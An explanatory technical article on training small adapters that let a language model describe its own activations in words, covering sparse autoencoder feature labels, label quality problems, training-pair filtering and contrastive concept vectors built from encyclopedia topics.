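# Training small adapters to describe a language model's activations in words

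## What an activation-to-text adapter does

An activation-to-text adapter is a small trained function that converts part of a language model's internal state into an input the model can process as if it were a word. A researcher asks the model what this artificial word means, and the answer serves as a description of the internal state. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network relate to its behaviour. Older tools in that field mostly return a number, a category or a single word, while an adapter produces a phrase, such as "event listener and callback function definitions in code", without needing a list of possible answers. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) reports descriptions of this kind from adapters with as few as 4,097 trained numbers, attached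 to an unchanged model of eight billion parameters.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. This vector, called the token's embedding, has 4,096 entries in the open model Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

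Neither component overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, with normalisation steps left out, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

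Attention carries information forward from earlier positions, so the activation at the last word of a phrase can represent the whole phrase. The activation also has as many entries as an embedding, and the first layer accepts any vector of that length, even one that matches no row of the lookup table. A soft token is a vector that a researcher puts in place of an embedding.

### Directions that stand for concepts

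The 4,096 numbers in an activation mean little individually. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so a concept may lie along any direction, meaning any fixed set of proportions among the numbers. Saying that a direction $\phi$ stands for a concept means that the projection $\phi^\top h$ is large when the concept is present, and that adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation pushes the model's output towards the concept. The linear representation hypothesis holds that activations are approximately weighted sums of such directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. The survey describes this as a useful approximation rather than a law. It works for many concepts, but researchers have found features that are not linear or that spread across several interacting subspaces. Training data for adapters usually rely on the hypothesis,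 because they pair one direction with one description.

Someone still has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that does this without labels, by breaking each activation into many features of which only a few are active at once. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, give its two steps. The encoder computes the feature strengths for an activation $x$ with $n$ entries:

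$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$: between about 16,000 and one million in Gemma Scope, against 3,584 for the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The function $\sigma$ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

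$$\lVert x - \hat{x}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error, the second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ fixes the exchange rate between them.

Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. If that feature has strength 3 on some token, the decoder adds three times column $i$ to the reconstruction. The decoder direction is therefore in the same space as the activations, so it can be used as a soft token. An SAE produces tens of thousands of these vectors without labels. The usual way to label one is to collect the texts on which its feature is most active and have a person or a language model look for what they share. Researchers call the automated version auto-interpretation.

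### Asking the model what the vector means

Two groups proposed the same shortcut in early 2024. A chat model can summarise or repeat a passage in its prompt without special training. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses this ability but replaces the passage with an activation. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents the same operation as part of a general framework.

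In the form that later work on adapters uses, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model on a source text and save the activation at a chosen layer and token. A decoder direction can take its place, in which case no source text is needed.
2. Write a second prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder: What is the meaning of "X"?
3. Begin the answer on the model's behalf with the words: The meaning of "X" is, followed by an opening quotation mark. The likeliest continuation is now a definition.
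4. Run the model on this second prompt, and swap the vector at the position of X for the saved one.
5. Let the model generate token by token, with the swap in force throughout, until it closes the quotation mark.

Details vary between papers. Chen and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, repeated the placeholder five times, asked for a summary instead of a meaning, and made the swap at layer 3. Pepper and colleagues made it at the embedding layer, before any computation, so the placeholder's own embedding cannot affect the answer.

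In the framework of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a researcher chooses the text, token position, model and layer that an activation comes from, and the second prompt, position, model and layer where it replaces another activation. The researcher also chooses a function $f$ that transforms the activation before it is inserted. The untrained method leaves the activation unchanged, $f(h) = h$, or multiplies it by a constant. An adapter is a trained $f$. The model that writes the description, here called the describing model, may be the model under study or a different one.

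An activation from the middle of a network is not an embedding, so it is not obvious that any of this should work. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the additive residual stream keeps representations similar enough across layers for one to stand in for another. Some results support this. Ghandeharioun's group took activations at the end of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. Activations from the first two layers produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. Those from layer 4 produced a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and those from layer 6 produced Diana, with her dates. The descriptions reflected more of the phrase at later layers, as the model assembled it from right to left.

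The quantitative evidence in *SelfIE* is more modest. On synthetic text-adventure games, the method recovered the state of an object, such as whether a door was open, in 60 to 80 per cent of cases. This was about as accurate as a supervised classifier trained on 100 examples. The prompt offered two possible states, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

Both groups also saw that the description can contain more than the activation does. A model that has written "Mount Everest" may well go on to write "is a popular tourist attraction", whatever the vector held. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each word $t_i$ of a description by the difference the swap makes to its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the words already written:

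$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

A score near zero means the model would have produced the word anyway. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the limit differently, noting that computation after the swap can add information from the model's general knowledge but nothing further from the source text, because the second prompt does not contain that text.

### Fluent and wrong

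A worse problem with the untrained method is the vector's length. A decoder direction has no natural length, and Lieberum's group rescale each one to length one during training. Activations do have a length, but it can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. Anyone injecting such a vector has to multiply it by some factor, called the injection scale, and the describing model was never trained on such inputs at any scale.

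Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, ran the untrained method on decoder directions from Gemma 2B and found the scale to be "a very sensitive hyperparameter". At low scales the model gave contradictory explanations. At high scales it wrote little more than that X was an expression with some particular referent. The workable range between these was narrow for most vectors and differed from one vector to the next. The model still wrote grammatical, confident definitions outside that range.

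They tried to find the right scale automatically using two signals. The first was the similarity between the feature's direction and the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, which shows whether the injected vector has affected that state. This similarity kept rising past the best scale. The second was the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. Entropy often dipped near the best scale, but it was usually lowest at scales that were too small, sometimes at zero. A weighted difference of the two signals worked better than either alone. Even so, when a judge model compared the results with existing auto-interpretation labels, agreement was about 51 per cent using all 32 scales and 54 per cent using the three that the combined signal ranked highest.

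Those percentages understate how well the method works. The researchers read 100 of the disagreements by hand. By a lenient standard, they found that only the self-explanation was correct in 33 cases and only the existing label in 9. By a strict standard, the counts were nearly equal, at 20 and 21. The existing labels were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5, an older model, had written them from only a few examples per feature. Still, the count suggests that a correct description often appears at some scale, though it is hard for the user to know which one.

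One example of the difficulty is a feature from Pepper and colleagues that becomes active on event-handling code, such as a function that runs when someone clicks a button. The percentages come from generation scoring, which tests a description by writing new text from it and checking whether the feature becomes active on that text.

| Injection scale | Untrained method | Score | With a trained adapter | Score |
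|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a small hill or burial mound | 0% | event listeners and callback functions in code | 100% |
| 2 | a device that reports an event, such as an alarm | 17% | code that defines a new event handler or callback | 98% |
| 3 | a formal meeting or announcement | 3% | code that defines an event-handling function | 100% |

Pepper's group acknowledges choosing this example for its contrast, but it illustrates a general problem. Each entry in the untrained column reads like a competent dictionary definition, and nothing in its style shows that it is wrong. The alarm entry at scale 2 is even close to correct.

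### Learning the map from examples

Instead of hunting for the right scale vector by vector, one can learn $f$ from vectors whose meaning is already known. Pepper and colleagues do this with the model's own weights frozen. Their basic form is the scalar affine adapter,

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

with one learned scale $\alpha$ and one learned bias vector $b$, hence 4,096 + 1 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. Each training example is a vector-label pair: a vector and a natural-language description of what it stands for. The training program puts $f(h)$ at the placeholder, runs the model over the question followed by the known description, and measures how much probability the model gave to each token of that description. It then adjusts $\alpha$ and $b$ to raise those probabilities. The bias, which is the same for every vector, turns out to steer the model towards the right kind of answer, while the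 vector supplies the particular content.

The adapter makes the result less dependent on the scale. Pepper's group tried six scales per feature and counted how many gave a description that activated the feature at least once in ten attempts. Many more features passed at all six scales with the adapter than without it, but some still failed at one or more, so the choice of scale still matters.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), from a different line of research, supports the same diagnosis. It reports that models sometimes need fine-tuning before they can explain their internal features, and that a small amount of fine-tuning clearly beats the untrained methods. This fine-tuning changes the describing model itself, as in LatentQA and Activation Oracles, whereas an adapter like Pepper's changes only the model's input.

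Anyone who sets out to train an adapter has to supply:

- vectors from the model under study, either decoder directions or contrastive vectors (the activation for one topic's prompt minus the mean activation over all topics' prompts);
- at least one description per vector, which may come from auto-interpretation or from a language model that knows the topic;
- a form of map, anywhere from the single factor $\alpha$ to a full matrix with 16.8 million entries for Llama-3.1-8B;
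- a loss, normally the cross-entropy on the tokens of the description;
- an injection scale, or a small set of scales to try on each vector;
- a test that does not depend on how plausible the description sounds.

### How it differs from probes and lenses

The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activation. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation and $g$ turns the scores $Wh + b$ into probabilities for categories such as "noun", "verb" and "adjective". Its designer must know the categories in advance and label examples of each. A probe for parts of speech, for example, has no output for whether the activation concerns event handlers.

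Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared linear probes with the untrained method on twelve tasks that involved recovering a fact from the activation of a name. The untrained method was significantly more accurate on six. It identified a company's chief executive 48 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the probe, but the probe was better at naming the broader class an object belongs to (66 against 55 per cent). The comparison is somewhat biased towards open-ended text. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, too few to train a probe well. The untrained method was also counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, while the probe had to rank the right answer first.

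The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the model's final step to an activation from the middle of the network, as though the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm a normalisation step. The output is a probability for every single token in the vocabulary. On some models it is of little use: for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token again. Their tuned lens corrects for the mismatch between layers with a learned affine map for each one,

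$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The tuned lens is much like an adapter, and the full-matrix form of an adapter has the same algebra. But the tuned lens sends the activation to the model's output, where one multiplication turns it into a ranking of single tokens. Such a ranking cannot express a concept like "code that defines a new event handler" well. An adapter sends the activation back to the model's input, so all the layers can process it and the model can use as many words as it takes to describe the concept.

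The tuned lens and the adapter also have different training targets. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction, and Belrose and colleagues point out that this gives it no incentive to learn anything beyond what the model has learned. But it therefore shows what the model is about to output, which may not be what the model is computing at that layer. An adapter is trained to match descriptions that come from outside the model. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore learn to elicit plausible descriptions with no basis in the vector. They argue that a scalar affine map has little capacity to do this, because it scales and shifts every vector in the same way and cannot memorise individual answers. However, the model that writes the descriptions has billions of parameters and can still add a likely guess that doesn't come from the vector.

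## Taking labelled directions from sparse autoencoders

The easiest way to get vector-label pairs is to download them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains one decoder direction per feature, and language models have already labelled the features of most large open SAEs. The vectors are ready to use, but the labels are a model's guesses from a few snippets of text, and many are poor.

### From activating texts to a label

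Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of the labelling process. They ran 10 million tokens of general text through the model under study and recorded where each SAE feature became active. For each feature, they selected 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed the feature's strength on each one. They then asked a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, to describe briefly what the snippets had in common. In one worked example in the prompt, the snippets contain "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is that the feature responds to common idioms in text with positive sentiment. The second model's description becomes the label for the feature's direction, which is its column in the decoder matrix.

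Where the usual method uses only the strongest snippets, Paulo's group sampled from the whole range of strengths, for reasons that come up below.

Labelling features this way costs an estimated $200 per million, or $20 per 100,000. Detection scoring, which checks a label by having a judge model use it to predict which texts activate the feature, costs about $588 per 100,000 features. This higher cost may be why many published labels have no score.

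In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 per cent of the features never became active in the 10 million tokens, so there were no examples from which to label them. Paulo and colleagues also expect poor labels for features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Llama, scored about as well as Llama's and a human's, although the researchers had not tuned their prompt for Claude.

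### Why the decoder direction

The encoder also has a vector for each feature, which need not point the same way as the decoder direction. Suppose an activation is the sum of two concepts in a two-dimensional space,

$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2, \qquad d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (0.6,\,0.8).$$

A linear detector that returns $a_1$ whatever the value of $a_2$ must be perpendicular to $d_2$. The vector $e_1 = (1,\,-0.75)$ is such a detector, since $e_1^\top d_1 = 1$ and $e_1^\top d_2 = 0$. But used as a soft token, $e_1$ would give the describing model the first concept minus some of the second, whereas $d_1$ would give it the first concept alone.

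Pepper and colleagues train on decoder vectors for a similar reason. Their rationale, which they do not present as a measured result, is that decoder vectors directly represent a feature's direction in activation space, while encoder vectors serve sparse reconstruction and may preserve less interpretable structure.

### The sets in use

Pepper's group trained on three families of SAEs. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a fourth, Gemma Scope 2, to fine-tune a language model to describe decoder directions. The last column gives the generation scores that Pepper's group measured for the original labels.

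| Set | Model under study | Layers used | Features per SAE | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 | 45,418 | 51% |
| Goodfire | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 50 | 61,521 | 50% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0 to 31 | about 32,000 or 131,000 | 37% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 20 | about 16,000 or 131,000 | 33% (larger SAE) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 1B, 4B and 27B | four per model | about 262,000 | not measured |

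The generation scores are somewhat biased towards Goodfire, because the model writes very short conversations in the test and Goodfire trained its SAEs on chat data. The Llama Scope SAEs come from a base model with no chat training. But Pepper and colleagues found that adapters trained on Goodfire's pairs had the highest generation scores even on Llama Scope features. They suggest that Goodfire's labels are either better or better suited to chat models.

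Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, published *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* in January 2025. The company removed about 30 per cent of the features from the 8B model's SAE and 3.5 per cent from the 70B model's before release, because they were dead (never active) or concerned harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crimes. Those percentages imply that each SAE originally had roughly 64,000 features, so the removals probably explain why the published sets differ in size. The removals also mean that an adapter trained on these pairs has seen few labels for harmful content, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use it to audit a model.

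Gemma Scope 2 is the newest of the four. Google DeepMind (2025) released it in December 2025 for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Labels for Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 come from Neuronpedia, a public website where each feature has a page showing its label and the texts that activate it. Researchers can search over 50 million features and other vectors on the site and download its labels in bulk. Neuronpedia also has machine-written labels for Goodfire's 70B SAE.

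### Too broad, too narrow, or no pattern at all

Two examples show how bad the labels for that SAE can be. Feature 45033 is labelled ["Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres"], which is four words from several languages, all containing the letter b. Feature 33425 is labelled "description noun category". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, wrote both labels.

Meng and colleagues checked by hand a random sample of 200 Neuronpedia labels for an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of the features, the most strongly activating texts had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45, or 11.5 per cent of the whole sample. Better labelling would not fix most of the failures, because no short phrase can describe a feature whose texts have no coherent pattern. These figures come from one layer of one SAE and may not hold for others.

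When a feature has a pattern, the choice of snippets affects how broad its label is. One feature in the study by Paulo's group responds to various senses of "buffer", to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. The labelling model described only the concept of a buffer when it saw just the snippets that activated the feature most strongly, and the label's detection accuracy was 74 per cent. When it saw snippets from the whole range of activation strengths, its label included the other words and accuracy rose to 93 per cent. The strongest snippets worked better for a feature about food and leftovers. They gave a good label with 89 per cent accuracy, while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions, articles and possessive words, with 54 per cent accuracy, where guessing scores 50. On average, the wider sample did better.

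*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also reports that machine-generated labels tend to be too broad and neglect features with several meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) attributes part of the problem to most methods allowing only one description per feature, even when the feature responds to several concepts.

### One label for many features

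A label can also be true of its feature but fail to identify it. The event-handler feature described earlier has the Goodfire label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which has a generation score of 2 per cent for that feature. Another 50 features have the same label, so 51 different vectors have the same target sentence in training, and those examples don't reward the adapter for distinguishing between them.

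McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often features share a label in a set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, all labelled by human experts. The set had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features across 18 layers.

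McCann also expresses the loss in bits. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ the number that have label $a$, then reading a feature's label provides

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits of information about which feature it is. Here $\log_2 722 \approx 9.50$ bits would identify a feature completely, and the labels provide 6.65, or 70 per cent. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

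The experts often knew more about a feature than their label expressed. For 39 of the 70 features with an additional note, they used a note to hedge the label with words such as "mostly" or "except". Notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing and several languages. The labels averaged three words, too few for such distinctions.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical SAE. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, so the set is far from a random sample of features. Some of the sharing is also harmless. If a model represents plural nouns at several layers, the same description may be right for each. This doesn't explain the sharing among the 51 Goodfire features, which are all at one layer.

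McCann expects machine labels to collide more often than human ones but has not measured it. Machine labels are often longer, which should make exact repeats rarer, though two differently worded labels can be equally vague. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that a significant fraction of machine labels cannot distinguish features with similar directions. Detection scoring does not reveal this problem because it tests each label against one feature at a time.

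### Labels that miss the effect on the output

These labels describe the texts that activate a feature, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that leads the model to produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its label based on those texts had a detection score of only 0.6. Among the features they tested at the same layer, those with poor labels of this kind tended to be slightly easier to describe by their effects.

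Four of the fifteen most common human labels in McCann's data, including "promotes singular verbs" and "predicts plural verbs", describe a feature's effect on the model's next word. Together, these four labels cover 66 features.

This gap matters more for training adapters than for browsing features. Later layers respond to the decoder direction, but the label is based on the inputs on which the encoder detects the feature. When a feature's cause and effect differ, as with the reputation feature, the training pair matches a vector that produces the effect with a description of the cause.

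Newer labelling methods address some of these faults. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent proposes competing explanations and tests them on new prompts, which produces better labels than writing them in one attempt. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a structured language, which makes descriptions more concise and consistent and equally accurate. Pepper's and Meng's groups both trained on ordinary machine-generated labels.

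### Filtering the pairs

Pepper's group accepted noisy labels, reasoning that a map fitted to thousands of pairs can average out individual errors. Meng's group filtered first, and their procedure has four steps.

1. Take every feature that has a Neuronpedia label and rank its stored texts by peak activation. Remove duplicates and keep up to 12. Cut each text to at most 18 tokens on either side of the peak, mark the peak token, and mark any stretch where the activation is at least 60 per cent of the peak.
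2. Show the label and texts to a judge model, Qwen3-30B. For each text, the judge decides whether the label covers the marked token. It then gives two ratings from 1 to 5: one for coherence, meaning how consistently the marked tokens play the same role (ignoring the label), and one for how specific the label is. A pair passes with at least 3 on both ratings and a match on at least 75 per cent of the texts.
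3. Show the surviving pairs to the same judge with a stricter prompt and only the first eight texts. A label that lists several terms now rates well only if they all describe one property.
4. Accept a pair for training if both ratings are at least 4 and the label matches at least 87.5 per cent of the texts, which is seven out of eight. The "gold" standard, used only for test sets, requires 5 on both ratings and the same share of matches.

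Under the prompts, a label that describes only the topic of the sentence does not count as a match, because the pattern has to be visible at the marked token. Text after that token cannot count as the cause, since the model processes text from left to right. Labels such as "sentence endings" can normally score at most 2 for specificity.

The researchers read 50 of the accepted pairs and found them generally sound. The number that pass varies by layer. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, at least 50,200 pairs passed, about 19 per cent of the SAE's features. The researchers set aside 2,200 of these for tests and kept the rest for training. At layer 31, too few passed to fill a training set of 24,000, which puts the pass rate below about 10 per cent, close to the 11.5 per cent from the hand check at the same layer.

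A strict filter also changes which kinds of feature the training set contains. Test labels in *SAEVerbalizer Data*, the group's public release, include "spinach", "Leonardo da Vinci", "jpeg file type" and "what would you". Many name a particular word or phrase, as expected when the rule ties the pattern to a single token. Features for a broad topic or a tone are more likely to fail the filter. The judge evaluates each feature separately, so many features with the same label can pass.

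### How many pairs are enough

Pepper's group trained scalar affine adapters on different fractions of the Goodfire set for the 8B model. Generation scores rose with more data, but the gains diminished beyond 20,000 to 30,000 pairs. The curve had a similar shape when they tested the same adapters on Llama Scope features. This suggests that the adapters learned something general from the extra pairs, rather than patterns specific to Goodfire's labels.

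Meng's group varied the training set from 1,500 to 48,000 filtered pairs at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. They measured the percentage of held-out features for which a judge model found that the new description agreed with the Neuronpedia label. The first and third columns each cover a random sample of 1,000 features. The second covers 200 low-numbered features, which this type of SAE prioritises during training.

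| Training pairs | Training standard | Gold, low-numbered | Gold, whole SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 74.0 | 41.3 |
| 3,000 | 38.4 | 76.0 | 40.7 |
| 6,000 | 41.8 | 76.0 | 44.2 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 80.5 | 49.2 |
| 24,000 | 51.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 56.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 1,500 pairs. After that, the score for the low-numbered features soon levels off, while the score for the gold sample from the whole SAE is still improving at 48,000 pairs. Small differences mean little because each figure, based on 1,000 features, has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and the researchers trained only one model at each dataset size. They also made a single pass through the data each time, so a larger dataset meant more training steps too.

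The two experiments do not estimate the same threshold, because generation scoring checks a description against the feature's behaviour, whereas Meng's measure checks it against another description. For example, a system that gave the event-handler feature its reference label, which 51 Goodfire features share, would agree perfectly with the reference but score 2 per cent on generation. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish that a description is correct, and they test only on features whose labels passed the filter. Their judge is also lenient, accepting a concept that is broader or narrower than the reference, or that has a strong direct association with it.

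The trained parts also differ greatly in size. Pepper's adapter has 4,097 trainable parameters, while Meng's group retrains all the layers above layer 16 of a 27-billion-parameter model, and those layers can keep learning detail from new examples for much longer. For a scalar affine adapter, the 20,000 to 30,000 pairs in Pepper's experiment are the more relevant guide to how many are needed. Goodfire's unfiltered sets are larger than that. With a filter as strict as Meng's, layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B would still supply enough pairs, but layer 31 might not.

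## Writing concept descriptions and computing a vector for each concept

A researcher can choose a concept, have a language model write descriptions of it, and then compute the vector that represents it in the model under study. This reverses the order of labelling an SAE feature, which means starting from a vector and guessing what it stands for, and it needs no SAE. Pepper and colleagues used this method to train adapters for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, for which they knew of no good public SAEs. The descriptions can be reused with any model, and only the vectors have to be recomputed.

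### From article titles to descriptions

Pepper's group released their dataset as fifty-thousand-things. Its topics come from Wikipedia's "Vital Level 5" list of roughly 50,000 articles on subjects considered essential to a comprehensive encyclopedia. The group made the dataset in four steps.

1. They gave the titles to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. For each title, Claude first had to settle on one meaning, so that "Bit" would mean a binary digit and not part of a screwdriver. It then wrote a request, such as "Tell me about bits (binary digits)", and five descriptions that varied in length and angle.
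2. They ran this labelling prompt over the whole list four times and merged the results. After the removal of duplicates, each topic had between 6 and 20 descriptions, with a mean of 16.9.
3. They kept one request per topic. Where the four runs had produced different wordings, Claude picked the most natural and least ambiguous one, or wrote a better one. At this point the dataset had 50,005 topics.
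4. They had Claude rate, from 0 to 10, how certainly all of a topic's descriptions referred to the same real thing. Only topics with a 9 or 10 stayed, which left 49,637.

The labelling prompt requires every description to identify its topic uniquely. For Heinrich Heine, it allows "the author of Die Lorelei" but not "German poet and writer of the 19th century", which fits many people. This rule addresses the problem of vague labels, such as the Goodfire label that was applied to 51 different features. By McCann's measure, descriptions that all met the rule would provide the full 15.6 bits needed to pick one topic out of 49,637. Some vague descriptions may remain, because the last step rates each topic's descriptions as a set, not individually.

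At least one description per topic also had to begin with something other than the article's title. For example, one sample description for factorials is "the n! notation for consecutive integer products". An adapter trained on these descriptions has to get the model to do more than repeat a name.

The rating step removed only 368 topics. It targets errors like one involving "Left Ginza", one of the two parts of the Ginza Rabba, the Mandaean scripture. In some runs, Claude instead described it as a sub-district of Ginza in Tokyo. Without the filter, a single vector would have had some training targets about a scripture and others about a shopping district.

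A mistake that Claude made in all four runs would not be caught. Pepper and colleagues consider this harmless, since they want a varied set of topics, not an accurate encyclopedia. That holds as long as the request to the model under study specifies the meaning Claude used, as in "Tell me about bits (binary digits)." If the request were only "Tell me about Left Ginza," the vector might represent the scripture while every description was about Tokyo.

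The roughly 840,000 descriptions cost about $300 in API fees, or $6 per thousand topics. Paulo's group estimated that SAE labels cost $0.20 per thousand features. The gap is much smaller per description, at $0.36 per thousand compared with $0.20, and this method doesn't require training an SAE first.

### From a request to a vector

The method for computing the vectors comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which injected known concepts into Claude models to test whether the models would notice. Lindsey first used texts that evoke a concept indirectly, but these were hard to control because different models may represent different concepts, and at different tokens, in response to the same text. A fixed request, "Tell me about {word}", was simpler and worked across models. Adding one of the resulting vectors to a model's activations at sufficient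 strength shifts its answers towards the word, which is some evidence that the vectors represent the words.

Pepper's group read the activation at the last token before the answer, which in a chat model's input is the line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. By then the model has processed the entire request but written nothing. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used layer 19 of 32 to match the layer of Goodfire's SAE. For the Qwen models, they computed vectors at every layer in the middle half of the network and pooled them.

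Much of the activation at that token should be the same whatever the topic, since in every case a user has asked for an explanation and the model is about to give one. To remove the shared part, they subtract the mean over all $N$ topics:

$$v_i = h_i - \bar h, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j, \qquad \hat v_i = \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert_2}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation for topic $i$ and $v_i$ is its contrastive vector. The adapter trains on $\hat v_i$, which is $v_i$ scaled to length one. The example below uses three topics and activations with two entries, and the mean activation is (3, 3).

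| Topic | Activation | Minus the mean | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (1, −2) | (0.447, −0.894) |
| B | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (3, 5) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |

For topic A, the length of (1, −2) is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.236$, and dividing both entries by it gives the last column.

Subtracting the mean matters because scaling a vector to length one keeps only its direction. If a large shared part added 10 to every entry above, the activations for A and B would be (14, 11) and (12, 13), which point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99). Subtracting the new mean, (13, 13), gives the same vectors as in the table, and the similarity between A and B falls to −0.45.

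Lindsey subtracts the mean over the other words only, whereas Pepper's mean includes the topic itself. After scaling, this makes no difference. If $\bar h_{-i}$ is the mean over all topics except $i$, then

$$h_i - \bar h = \frac{N-1}{N}\,(h_i - \bar h_{-i}),$$

so the two versions point in the same direction.

The vectors do depend on which topics are on the list. If topic C had the activation (6, 8), the mean would be (4, 4) and A's vector would become (0, −3), even though A's activation had not changed. In a list of 49,637 topics, a single topic hardly moves the mean, but the overall mix of topics does. Anything that all the topics have in common disappears from the vectors, presumably including their suitability for an encyclopedia article. These contrastive vectors also have no natural opposite. As Lindsey points out, each compares one example with the mean of many, so the negative of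 the vector for "heat" has no obvious meaning and need not represent cold.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) used 44,673 of the topics for training and held back 4,964. All the vectors lie close to a small subspace of the 4,096-dimensional space, which affects the choice of map.

### Subjects, but few behaviours

Someone auditing a model may want to know whether it is flattering the user, about to refuse, or predicting a plural noun next. Although an encyclopedia has articles on flattery and plurals, the request "Tell me about flattery" produces the vector of a model about to explain flattery, which may not resemble the vector of a model that is flattering someone.

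The alternative is to compute the vector from text that has the property, rather than from a request about it, as Lindsey did in an early example. To get a vector for text in capital letters, Lindsey subtracted the activation for a control prompt from the activation for a prompt in capitals. When this vector was present in its activations, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting.

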